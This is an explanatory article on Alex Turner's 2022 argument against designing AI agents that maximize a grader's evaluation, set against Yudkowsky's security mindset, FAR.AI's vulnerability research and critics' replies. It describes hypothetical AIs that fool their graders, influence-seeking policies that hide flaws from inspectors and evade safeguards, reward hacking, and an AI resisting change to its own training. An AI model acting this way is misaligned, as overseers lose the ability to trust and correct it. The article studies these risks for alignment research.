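# Alex Turner's argument against designing alignment around worst-case adversarial inputs

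## Why some researchers treat alignment as a security problem

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intend. Some researchers hold that an AI's goals, and any procedure that judges its plans, must give the right answer even on the worst possible input, because a sufficiently intelligent system will find that input. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this requirement comes from one way of designing an AI, and that another design would not have it.

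Turner is a research scientist on the Scalable Alignment team at Google DeepMind. MATS's profile *Alex Turner*, from a program that trains alignment researchers, lists earlier work on theorems about power-seeking in AI agents, on a penalty for harmful side effects, and on "steering vectors", which change a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activations. In 2022 Turner was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and published the argument in four posts on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears:

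- *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, with Garrett Baker (November 2022)
- *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (November 2022)
- *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (November 2022)
- *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (December 2022)

### An AI that should make diamonds

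Turner's usual example is an AI whose designers want it to make as many diamonds as possible. One way to build it is to combine an actor that proposes plans with a grader that scores each plan by its expected number of diamonds. The grader might be a neural network, a formula, or a prediction of what a group of careful people would conclude after studying the plan for a long time.

This design divides alignment into two problems, as many researchers do. Outer alignment is finding a training objective that would be good if a model pursued it, which here means a grader whose scores track diamonds. Inner alignment is getting the trained model to pursue that objective, which here means an actor that aims for high scores. Turner disputes this division in his December post. According to CHAI's notice of the post (2023), his thesis is that each step of the strategy contains either a serious and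 unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

An adversarial input, here a plan, makes the grader return a high score for something the designers would reject. Suppose the grader predicts the score a human panel would give. Some possible plan would probably confuse or manipulate the panel into giving an enormous score, even though the plan makes no diamonds. Nobody would write such a plan by accident. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and an actor that selects plans only for their scores has no reason to reject this one.

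### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has done the most to bring the habits of computer security into alignment. The central text is MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue in which a security professional named Coral instructs a philanthropist named Amber. Coral starts with a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, and so has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input is a bad one with probability 10⁻²³⁰⁰. At a billion inputs a second, the expected wait for a bad one is about 10²²⁹¹ seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Testing on random inputs will therefore never reveal the flaw, but someone who understands the program may find it in an afternoon.

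Amber takes this to mean that security is hard because the opponent may be clever. Coral says this is almost right, but that the optimization matters more than the opponent. Any process that selects for unusual outcomes will push a system into states its designer never imagined, whether or not anyone intends harm. This extends the argument from hackers to AI, since a powerful AI is itself such a process.

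The dialogue also distinguishes two kinds of caution. An ordinary paranoid who worries about a stolen password file encrypts the file and hides the key. Someone with the security mindset notices that an attacker might trick the machine into recovering the passwords, and so stores only a one-way hash of each one. Hiding the key makes it harder to attack an assumption that the case for the system's safety depends on, while hashing removes the assumption. By the same reasoning, AI designers should write code that is safe however fast a system improves itself, rather than rely on an estimate of that speed.

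Yudkowsky puts this in its most general form in *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), which asks what would happen if an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be disaster, only ignorance and weakness were keeping the program in check, and its designers should have written a different one. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* explains why this standard is so much harder to meet than that of ordinary engineering. A bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, while a cryptographer needs a design that withstands every attack an opponent could think of. Success is also harder to confirm, because surviving a thousand attacks is only probabilistic evidence that the design will survive the next one.

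Yudkowsky concludes from all this that a system should have no internal opponent, rather than that its graders should be built to withstand a superintelligence. MIRI's dialogue warns against ever running "a search that will hurt you if the search comes up non-empty", and calls it silly to run one and then try to block whatever it finds. Turner also wants a system with no internal opponent, and quotes a similar principle of Yudkowsky's in the first two posts. They disagree about how hard such a system is to get and whether it would still need worst-case guarantees.

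### Useful systems and secure systems

In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), Ben Pace argues that an adversary will appear unless designers take special care. In most engineering, understanding a system better makes it both more useful and safer. Pace argues that AI research is different in kind because its aim is to create optimizers stronger than any that now exist. A flawed bridge falls down, whereas a flawed AI may be optimizing powerfully for something else. Pace extends the analogy by comparing such an AI to a bridge that looks for its own weaknesses and hides them from the inspectors until it can use them.

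Pace borrows the mechanism from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Training searches over many possible policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence will also score well, because performing well is a way to gain influence. Safeguards meant to catch such policies fail once the policies are capable enough to evade them. The argument depends heavily on how often training would produce such a policy, which neither Christiano nor Pace claims to know.

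On this view, fixing problems as they appear isn't enough. Pace discusses a remark by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add new terms to an AI's objective after seeing bad behavior. That is a fair reply for a coffee machine but not for a government network, where an intruder is already inside and acting by the time anyone notices. Partial transparency has a similar weakness. If prison guards start watching one office block, Pace suggests, the work there improves and the tunneling moves to the next block.

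Rohin Shah, whose earlier comments had prompted the post, replied beneath it that there doesn't have to be an adversary attacking the safeguards in the first place. A detector for dangerous optimization must be very reliable, he argued, because a chance failure could let a real adversary arise, but a very low rate of chance failure is a weaker requirement than resistance to an intelligent attack. Shah's argument assumed that AI would improve gradually, and he expected to be much less optimistic if it improved in a sudden jump. A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that Yudkowsky thinks most of the difficulty lies in reaching a state where no powerful adversary arises, which he doesn't think designers can take for granted.

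### Vulnerable helpers

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, made a concrete case for the security view in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for aligning a powerful "main" system rely on "helper" systems to train or check it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate the main model's outputs, and a helper network called the reward model learns to predict those ratings. The reward model then acts as a grader, and the main model is trained to get high predicted ratings from it. FAR.AI argues that helpers will have exploitable flaws, and that a main system will exploit them if it gains by doing so.

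How much the main system gains from exploiting the helper depends on the method. FAR.AI rated the incentive as high wherever the helper's output is the training signal, since training then rewards the exploitation directly. This covers learned reward models and "scalable oversight", where AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. The incentive is low when the main system only imitates human examples, but imitation also limits it to about human performance. The incentive is in between when an auditing tool only inspects the finished model. The model gets no reward for fooling the tool, but a developer whose model fails an audit will probably adjust the training and try again, and each retry gives the model another chance to fool the tool.

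FAR.AI supported its claim that helpers will be vulnerable by pointing to the poor record of defending image classifiers. Researchers had known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it. Ten years later, the best classifiers reached 91.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. A leading defense with provable guarantees reached only 77.8% against very small changes and 54.6% against slightly larger ones that people still could not see. Nicholas Carlini, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers, presented the history of adversarial machine learning as a warning about where alignment might be in ten years.

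Flaws can persist even in a system that is far better than any human at its task. FAR.AI's researchers showed this with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version in 97% of games. A later adversary won 76% of games even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, though about two thousand are enough for strongly superhuman play. Go should have been a favorable case, since Go programs are built to withstand an opponent.

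These results are good evidence that capable networks have exploitable flaws and that much weaker systems can find them. They are weaker evidence that a system would be motivated to exploit such flaws, because the researchers built the adversary solely to beat KataGo. For that claim, FAR.AI relied on the structure of training and on cases such as reward models that give high scores to gibberish, which force developers to penalize a language model for drifting too far from its original behavior. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be. It was most excited about alignment methods that would still work with vulnerable parts, rather than about hardening the helper systems. This preference is closer to Turner's position than the rest of its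 argument is.

### Three different adversaries

This literature uses "adversarial" for at least three situations, and researchers often draw a conclusion about one from an argument about another.

An outside attacker is a person trying to make someone else's AI misbehave, such as a user who writes a prompt to get around a chatbot's rules or the team that beat KataGo. The AI is the target, and its owner can restrict access to it.

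The attacker may also be another AI. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers a case in which a hostile state's AI, or a misaligned AI that has already escaped human control, tricks a well-intentioned system into acting against human interests. A more capable AI could deceive the system despite its good values.

The remaining adversary is the system's own search for high scores. One part of the design searches for whatever scores best, and another part has to avoid being fooled by what it finds. *AI safety mindset* gives an example. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would take up science and art, since both find patterns in the world. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would score far higher by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and then reveal the key, so that apparent noise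 suddenly compresses to almost nothing. The AI would do this without any malice, and disconnecting it from the internet would not help.

Turner's argument concerns one part of this internal search, the search that a trained agent carries out when it plans. FAR.AI's argument is broader because its "adversary" may be only the training algorithm, which strengthens whatever scored well, even if no agent intends to cheat. A design that removes the agent's motive to fool its grader therefore doesn't automatically remove the pressure that training puts on a reward model.

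### Pope's reply, and the answers to it

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher and ally of Turner's, made the most direct criticism of the security analogy in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a long response to a podcast interview. Pope doubts that intuitions from computer security apply to machine learning at all. He argues that most fields are not like security, and that machine learning results surprise everyone so often that intuitions borrowed from other fields deserve suspicion.

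A security measure that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. Pope argues that a training method that yields an AI with good values 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, because the training algorithm does not adapt to defeat it. Released models do face adversaries, but these are users, not the models themselves. ChatGPT, for example, did not steer ordinary conversations toward inputs that would make it break its own rules.

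Pope also denies that good values require perfect robustness. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion would make any person act badly, but nobody concludes that all people are misaligned. Pope's test is whether an agent seeks or avoids inputs that would corrupt its values, and people mostly try to avoid being tortured. Pope grants that a badly failed attempt at alignment would create a real adversary, but argues that this possibility does not make today's work adversarial, because an AI that does not yet exist cannot interfere with it.

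A reader on LessWrong objected that Pope had left out the main intelligence involved, the AI itself. The reader argued that security differs from ordinary software engineering because the system "is thinking back", and methods that work on a system that isn't thinking about them may fail on one that is. Pope answered that the laws governing training do not think back, but agreed that a misaligned AI would. The reader accepted this, but replied that training searches for a program that does well on a given objective and dataset. If most choices of objective and dataset lead to misaligned programs, designers need the security mindset when they choose, before any adversary exists. The two ended up agreeing about nearly everything except whether most choices do lead to misaligned programs, which the analogy with computer security doesn't settle. Pope thought large pretrained models had already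 made great progress on picking up what a limited training signal is meant to convey, while the reader thought the target was narrow and most choices would miss it.

Another answer does not involve an actor and a grader. The LessWrong post *Where does adversarial pressure come from* concedes that a generator of all possible plans is an unnatural thing to build, and asks why anyone wouldn't build a generator of plans similar to past ones. It argues that the pressure comes from learning itself, because a safety assumption fails only if it is false, and the first task of any learning system is to find out what is true. For example, if developers delete some dangerous material from the training data, a capable enough learner may use the gap to infer what was there. The developers would then prefer a less capable system, and the post argues that this preference makes the situation adversarial.

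The argument works for deleted data, because the developers' only aim was to keep the system from knowing something, and learning alone defeats that aim. It is less convincing about goals. A diamond-making AI that discovers how to fool its human judges has learned a fact about people, just as a psychologist who studies persuasion has. Whether the AI uses that fact depends on whether fooling the judges serves its goals. Turner's case begins with the actor-and-grader design, in which fooling the judges does serve them.

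## Turner's case against agents that maximize an evaluation

Turner objects to agents he calls grader-optimizers, whose main or only aim is a high output from some grader. If the designers of the diamond-making AI perfectly trained its actor to seek high ratings, the actor would make diamonds only as a means to that end, and would pick a plan without diamonds if that plan rated higher.

This claim is about how the finished agent makes decisions. Rewarding an agent during training doesn't by itself make it a grader-optimizer. Rewarding a robot for touching diamonds changes its network, which may then steer toward diamonds, shiny objects or something nobody thought of. Turner also isn't describing an AI that breaks into the computer running the grader and changes the score, since the grader needn't physically exist. A plan's score could be the rating Albert Einstein would give it after long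 thought, and an actor could still look for plans he would overrate.

Using evaluations to make choices is fine too. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is trying to have fun. But someone whose only goal is to find the plan they would rate most fun would accept a plan that tricked them into a high rating and led to a boring day.

### Evaluation-child and value-child

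Turner explains the difference with a story about a mother whose son is in trouble at school. She can make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, or she can make him care about actually working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first version of the son "evaluation-child" and the second "value-child".

At first the two boys act alike. Evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, which predicts a plan's results and adds a rating for hard work to a rating for good behavior. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model rates plans that involve the teacher slightly too high, and the boy starts to work a little less and spend more time near the teacher. As he gets smarter, he studies the model itself and finds that if he writes a certain string of symbols on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees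 to the left, the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Since he only wanted high ratings, he has no reason not to do it.

Value-child could discover the same fact about his mother, but scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work, so he has no use for it. He can still make mistakes. A reader suggested to Turner that value-child might read popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and die when a friend attempted it. Turner agreed that this could happen and that value-child would have overestimated the plan. But unlike evaluation-child, value-child isn't looking for such errors.

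Many readers saw this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Turner thinks this label obscures the mechanism, and compares two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white. Their goals differ, but Turner expects that a superintelligent version of either would make diamonds. An AI that aims for high evaluations of diamonds would not, because it gains from any plan that raises the evaluation without making diamonds. The comparison depends on a superintelligent fanatic's own idea of a diamond remaining reliable, which Turner's critics dispute.

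### Simple goals and exhaustive search

Turner argues that the trouble doesn't come from the complexity of human values, because simpler goals are no easier to grade. A superintelligent actor that searches over everything it could do in the world will find a way to fool its grader, even if the goal is petting dogs, planting flowers, moving one strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe. Turner infers that the design adds a large, fixed amount of difficulty whatever the goal is. Much depends on the range of plans the grader must judge. In tic-tac-toe, an actor could find many ways to exploit a checker that must judge the effects of arbitrary actions, but it would have nothing to exploit if the checker saw only legal moves on a board.

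Turner makes the same objection to argmax planning, in which an agent considers all possible plans and executes the one with the highest score. No real agent can do this, but theorists use it as an idealization. The standard example is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly general agent that chooses its actions by brute-force search. Turner goes through several scoring rules for diamonds that such an agent might use:

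- The score is the verdict of enhanced humans who study the plan for 5,000 years. Some plan will manipulate them too, just as it would an ordinary panel.
- The score is a forecast of how many diamonds will exist in 100 years. The search will favor plans on which the forecast is badly wrong, or plans that make diamonds exist briefly on the day of the count.
- The score is the strength with which a plan activates a humanlike concept of diamonds inside the AI. The search will find whatever object activates the concept most, which probably isn't a diamond.

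Adding a rule that rejects suspicious plans doesn't help, in Turner's view, because the rule must then be right about every possible plan.

Turner also appeals to Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle, which rules out designs with an internal opponent. The actor and the grader in a grader-optimizer work against each other, like a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

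### How large the grader's errors must be

Turner describes the problem as an extreme case of the optimizer's curse. When someone scores several options with some error and picks the highest, the winner's score is usually too high, because a lucky error helped it win. The overestimate grows with the number of options, but it doesn't always lead to a bad outcome.

Suppose each plan's true value and the grader's error are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the plan's score is their sum. The highest-scoring plan is overestimated by an average of 0.6 among 3 plans, 1.8 among 100, and 3.4 among a million. But value and error contribute equally to a high score, so that plan's true value averages the same amounts. A wider search therefore finds better plans, even though it overestimates them more. Anyone who knows the two distributions can correct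 the scores by halving them all, which doesn't change which plan is chosen.

Now suppose that one plan in a million fools the grader into returning 10 million, as the blackboard trick does, and that such plans are worth 0 on average.

| Plans drawn at random | Average overestimate from ordinary errors | Chance of drawing a plan that fools the grader | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
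| 3 | 0.6 | 0.0003% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.01% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1% | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 10% | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 63% | 1.3 |

The agent does best here when it searches somewhat fewer than 100,000 plans. Searching more than that makes the result worse, and an agent that searches widely enough does no better than one that picks a plan at random.

The table also applies only if the actor draws plans at random. Evaluation-child works out how the grader computes its scores and finds the plan that fools it, so that plan's rarity offers no protection. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that an exploit also becomes more likely as the main system gets more computing power to develop one.

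Turner's argument depends on graders that are extremely wrong about some plans. If a grader's error is never more than e, the plan it scores highest has a true value within 2e of the best plan's, however cleverly the actor searches.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out a general version of this condition. It writes the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error, and examines how the average V changes when an agent accepts only plans that score above a rising threshold. Suppose that X is independent of V and light-tailed, so that large errors become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution. Then the average V rises without limit, provided that V has no upper bound. Suppose instead that X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential, and that V has a sufficiently lighter tail. Then the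 average V approaches what it would be without selection, because a huge score nearly always comes from a huge error, as with the blackboard trick.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, though its scores on strings of random tokens were harder to interpret. An automated search for high-scoring strings reached a reward of only 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output. This is some evidence against assuming that a 10-million plan exists for every grader, but it is weak evidence about Turner's case, because these were fairly small models that scored text rather than plans for acting in the world, and the search was far weaker than a superintelligence. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that error and value are independent in practice,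 and they expect that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors.

### Repairs to the actor and grader

Turner considers several ways to rescue the design, including making the grader smarter along with the actor so that the actor never gets far enough ahead to fool it. This is plausible because judging a plan is usually easier than thinking of one, but Turner replies that judging stops being easier when the planner knows how the judge works and writes the plan to mislead it. Humans can already fool each other, and Turner sees no reason why the grader would become harder for the actor to fool as both get smarter.

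Rohin Shah thought Turner was imagining a grader that sees only the finished plan. A good grader could also read the reasoning behind the plan and examine the actor's training history. It could reject any plan that would make the actor much smarter without doing the same for the grader. Shah's grader would be much harder to fool than evaluation-child's mother, but nobody has shown how to build one that stays ahead of a superintelligent actor.

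Another repair is satisficing, which means accepting any plan whose score passes a threshold. Turner worries that most plans above a high threshold would be terrible. Evaluation-child might need more actions to persuade his mother directly than to write a program that becomes superintelligent and persuades her for him. The shorter sequence leaves more of the plan free to vary. With ten possible actions at each step, a sequence that is five steps shorter fits into about 100,000 times as many plans of a given length. A random choice among the top-scoring plans would then almost certainly release the superintelligence. Kwa and colleagues suggest that their threshold result could model a satisficing agent, so satisficing may work well if the grader's errors are light-tailed and independent of value. They also note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe. Turner expects that if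 designers cap the score at 1, many bad plans will reach the cap alongside the good ones.

Quantilizing means choosing at random from, say, the top 1% of some base distribution of plans. It looks better in the worked example than Turner's brief reply suggests. No plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the chance of choosing a fooling plan is at most 1 in 10,000, and a smarter actor can't raise it. The average true value is 1.9. Turner asks where the base distribution would come from. Random sequences of actions hardly ever produce diamonds, so even the top 1% of them would be mostly useless. Plans like those people write would be a safer base, but they would keep the AI close to what people could have thought of themselves.

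Turner does not object to using a grader during training to make an actor care about diamonds. The resulting actor would be a version of value-child.

### Whether a competitive agent has to argmax

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected that an AI designed not to argmax would lose to one that does if the two competed with equal resources, for instance economically. If so, developers who followed Turner's advice would fall behind those who didn't. Turner thought the argmaxing agent would be the one at a disadvantage, because an agent that considers every plan must consider the ones that would fool or damage it, and then spend more effort making its own judgment withstand them. He thought an agent would do better to choose what to think about next and leave large parts of the space of possible plans unexplored.

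That is a good answer about literally exhaustive search, but nobody can run such a search, and Dai's worry doesn't depend on it. When another reader proposed that real agents would use softmax, which chooses at random but strongly favors high scores, Dai answered that the same argument applies. A different critic pointed out that some algorithms reach the result of an exhaustive search without trying the plans one by one, and asked why the plans that a limited agent skips should happen to be the dangerous ones. Knowing which plans to skip would already require solving much of the alignment problem.

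Dai also pointed out that people don't argmax and still fall for cults and financial manias. Even people's limited searching turns up dangerous ideas fairly often, and an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. Turner agreed that people fall for such ideas but said the original point was about agents whose design makes them search for such ideas. In the table's terms, Turner's advice removes the directed search but leaves the random draws, and a million random draws are enough to do harm.

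Dai then asked whether a person who considers enough plans eventually becomes a grader-optimizer. Turner said no, as long as the high scores are a side effect of planning rather than its purpose. One test is to imagine offering the agent the highest-scoring plan that exists. A grader-optimizer would want to execute it immediately, while an ordinary person might be curious about it but wouldn't want to carry it out just because of its score.

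### Which graders the argument covers

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought that Turner was really arguing against simple graders that never change, look only at a plan's consequences and have to judge an enormous range of plans. A grader that kept learning and marked plans down for seeming sketchy might do much better. Byrnes added that in one sense every agent follows a grader, since people do what feels to them like a good idea, but only a hedonist makes plans to get that feeling. Turner didn't disagree with this last point. After they talked, Turner blamed the apparent dispute on unclear writing, and on December 26, 2022 added a note to the first post saying that the term applies only when the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimizes. The note clarifies the definition but doesn't answer the point about better graders, which would presumably make fewer of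 the extreme errors that Turner's argument depends on.

Another reader described a grader that no plan can fool, because it gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had raised a similar counterexample months earlier. Turner conceded the point and narrowed his claim to say that nobody knows how to design an argmax agent that finds a plan its designers could not have specified and that does what they wanted, even if they only wanted ten diamonds.

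Dai gave an example that challenges the narrower claim too, in which the grader is a simulation of a far wiser humanity. The simulation could work out a good plan, give a score of 1 to that exact text, and give 0 to any other. Turner called this a good point, and tentatively replied that the simulation would also have to understand the context in which the actor runs the plan, because the same text might do something else there. Dai acknowledged that this was not a realistic way to build an aligned AI. The example does show that the problem is what people can build rather than maximizing a score as such, and Turner had already accepted that safe scoring functions exist in principle.

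### Whether a grader-optimizer works against itself

Turner's second post describes Bill, who wants only to believe that he has diamonds and studies neuroscience to delude himself better. Shah saw nothing incoherent in Bill. Someone can call Bill's belief a mistake only if they suppose he should have wanted the diamonds. AIXI is a purer case, since its reward comes from outside and it has no other standard by which the reward could be wrong. Giving up the pursuit of reward would not serve its interests any better, so it isn't working against itself.

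Charles Foster, defending Turner, had argued that even a misaligned agent would abandon grader-optimization if it thought about it, but now admitted that this claimed too much. Turner replied that the conflict involves the whole system of people and AI, because the designers must harden the grader against an actor they built to beat it. Turner also accepted that once a robust grader exists, the two designs should need about the same computing power. This version of the argument survives the AIXI example, but it is more modest, since it gives designers a reason not to build a grader-optimizer without giving a grader-optimizer any reason to change. Shah answered that designers who instill values directly have a similar conflict with their AI if the values come out slightly wrong.

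## Turner's alternative: values that need not withstand every input

Designers who decide against building agents that maximize evaluations need another account of what it means for an AI to want diamonds. Turner takes one from shard theory, which he and Pope developed to explain how people acquire values through learning. Shard theory treats a value as an influence on decisions, or "shard", that past reinforcement built up and that only some situations activate. For example, if a student values doing well at school, then in many situations part of the student's thinking favors plans that lead to learning, good grades or the respect of classmates. A values-executor is an agent that decides by such values rather than by how a grader would score its plans.

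### What it takes to value candy

Turner breaks down a liking for candy into rules such as these:

- If the thing in the center of view looks like candy, grab it.
- If hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and the current plan could lead to candy, make getting candy a subgoal.
- If someone says "candy" and hunger is above 20, salivate.

A real liking would consist of a few thousand such rules, formed by tens of thousands of rewarding experiences over a lifetime. The person would still like candy if the third rule disappeared, or if it responded to the word "sweets" or to a lower level of hunger. But if the concept of flowers replaced the concept of candy in every rule, the person would start eating flowers.

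Turner concludes that imperfect values can be good enough. A student who cares slightly more about grades may practice test-taking tricks, and one who cares slightly more about learning may forget a quiz while reading about physics, but both will probably do well at school. Even a value that fails badly in some situations can be good enough if the agent avoids them. Turner imagines a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one particular vacation home. If he knows this about himself, he will avoid the house and try to change. Avoidance doesn't protect against a grader's errors, because an argmax planner seeks out the plan that the grader overrates most.

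Losing a rule is a mild test, though, because a rule that promotes the wrong thing could do much more damage. Rohin Shah's main objection was about rules of that kind.

### Values as guides to the search

Turner also argues that an agent's values direct its search for plans rather than being what the search maximizes. He describes an agent's policy as a function from mental contexts to actions, and a shard as part of the machinery that computes this function. A grader takes in a plan and returns a number, so an actor can search for the plan that scores highest. A shard needn't return a number, so there may be nothing to maximize. Someone who searched for whatever most strongly activated their candy shard would probably find a strange stimulus rather than candy, however much they liked candy.

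The third post's last claim is that an agent able to think about its own thinking will avoid inputs that its values would not withstand, because those values also influence what it chooses to think about next. Suppose the diamond-making AI could either work on its synthesis methods or consider plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, which might trick it into believing that the simulation makes diamonds. It predicts that the second option would lead to few diamonds, so it works on synthesis. Like value-child, it may still overrate a plan by accident.

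Turner sketched such an agent in pseudocode. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five modifications, and accepts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no improvement. Shah asked why this wasn't a grader-optimizer, since the modifications seem to serve only to raise the diamond shard's output. By Turner's account, he and Shah came to agree that it wasn't one, but that an agent seeking an idealized form of human approval would be. But the loop still selects for high outputs, and if it ran long enough, it would presumably reach plans that the shard overrates. The agent's protection is its ability to foresee which lines of thought will mislead it, and Turner said he had no satisfying pseudocode for this ability.

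Shah doubted that reflection would protect a value from slow erosion. In his example, an AI runs fleets of diamond factories and thinks of a change that saves energy but adds impurities. At that scale even a 0.001% energy saving is large, so the AI spends some time considering whether the product would still count as diamond. Shah said one could describe this as a search for errors in the AI's own concept. Charles Foster answered that an AI set on making diamonds would notice the danger. It might look for savings that didn't raise this question, or find a way to commit itself to 99.9% purity before accepting any impurity. Foster guessed, with low confidence, that the AI would end up tolerating roughly the level of impurity it had known when it first formed the concept.

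### Loss as a chisel

*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* moves from how the finished agent makes decisions to how designers should train it. Turner criticizes the strategy of solving outer alignment and then inner alignment, which he took from an interview with Paul Christiano, though he doesn't say that Christiano favors it. Christiano told Turner that the reward needn't match human values exactly, as long as the agent can't predict where the two differ. This requirement is weaker than an exact match, but it gets harder to meet as the agent gets better at predicting.

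Turner first claims that designers can align an AI without robust grading, meaning scores that stay correct on every plan the agent could think of. Researchers have failed to write a safe objective even for simple tasks, and many took this as evidence that alignment is hard. Turner sees it as evidence against trying to write such an objective, because he would expect the same failures whether or not it is hard to shape an AI's values through training.

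Turner's second claim is that loss and reward are inputs to a calculation that slightly changes the network's weights during training. If an agent puts away some trash and gets a reward, the update strengthens the computations that led to that action, making them more active in similar situations. The network never has to represent the reward itself. Turner therefore compares loss to a chisel, because it carves computations into the network without having to resemble them.

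Animal trainers work this way. To teach a dog to stand on its hind legs, a trainer first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws slightly. The treat is useful because of what it develops in the dog. The trainer doesn't value the raised paws for their own sake, as Turner puts it in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, a reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster from AI.

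Shah accepts this description of training. He calls the usual view, that training optimizes a network to get reward, the "Newtonian mechanics" of deep learning. Turner's view is the "quantum mechanics", more accurate but harder to reason with. Turner is willing to use the simpler view for chess, where a program can check who won. He also agrees that designers should generally reward good behavior and penalize bad behavior, but he rejects the idea that the reward must be sensible in situations far outside anything that happens in training.

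The chisel view also changes which rewards matter. A superintelligent AI could set its own learning rate to zero if it didn't want to change, so Turner thinks reward signals late in training hardly matter. This suggests to him that designers should concentrate on early and middle training, when the AI is also easier to supervise.

Turner applies the same reasoning to a very simple scheme, in which designers reward an AI whenever it makes them smile. This would be a disaster if a superintelligence treated the reward as an objective to maximize. But when the rewards are used to shape the AI's values during training, the scheme fails only if no likely series of them would produce an AI that cares about people, and Turner says nobody has shown that. He isn't proposing the scheme, and he grants that a plan can fail even if nobody knows how it would. He wants researchers to work out what simple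 rewards do to a network before they debate complicated ones.

### How people came by their values

Turner's third claim is that human values arose without inner alignment to the brain's reward circuitry. Researchers often compare AI training to evolution, which selected for genetic success but produced people who mostly care about other things. Turner compares it to learning within one lifetime. Some reward circuits, for example, respond to sugar and reinforce whatever led to it. But a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to activate his reward circuits. Turner says the soldier is acting on values formed by earlier reinforcement. Such values are usually called inner alignment failures. Pope argues that these failures are the only process known to have produced human values, so designers who try to prevent them are ruling out the only method known to have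 worked.

People would be worse off if they did maximize the output of their reward circuitry. Turner describes a woman whose doctors put an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found that it also gave her erotic pleasure, spent whole days pressing the button, and lost interest in her husband and children until her family made her get help. The case supports Turner's point that reward circuitry isn't safe to maximize, but it is less reassuring about how well values hold up against such inputs. She hadn't sought an input that would override her concern for her family, but once she had one, that concern did little to protect her.

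Turner anticipates the objection that engineers didn't build planes with flapping wings. He answers that if people had turned out to be inner-aligned to a faithful reward signal, he would have counted that as evidence for the standard strategy, so the opposite finding must count as evidence against it. He puts the strength of this evidence at about one bit, which doubles the odds against the strategy, for example from even to two to one.

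That modest figure seems about right. There are billions of people, but they all have the same kind of brain, and nobody designed its reward circuitry to give people particular values. The human case shows that a learning system can end up caring about things other than reward, but not that a designer can choose what it cares about.

Humans also have many values, and Turner expects the same of AIs. Designers therefore wouldn't have to get all of an AI's values right, because an AI that cared about both people and paperclips would look for plans that served both. But if its concern for people were weak, it might get rid of that concern, much as Turner imagines a person deciding that their aversion to spiders is silly and removing it through therapy. Turner's standard example is an AI that cares only about a simple quantity such as diamonds, but he doesn't expect anyone to build one, and was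 80% confident that training one would be very hard.

### The dangers of demanding robustness

Daniel Ziegler, another alignment researcher, described a version of the split that requires two guarantees: designers can grade every training situation that the AI can understand, and the AI makes at least an adequate decision in every situation it meets after deployment. Turner thinks both are too strong. No human would behave adequately in every possible situation, and even Gandhi would probably go on a killing spree in some of them. Turner would rather have an AI that is nice to begin with and wants to stay that way.

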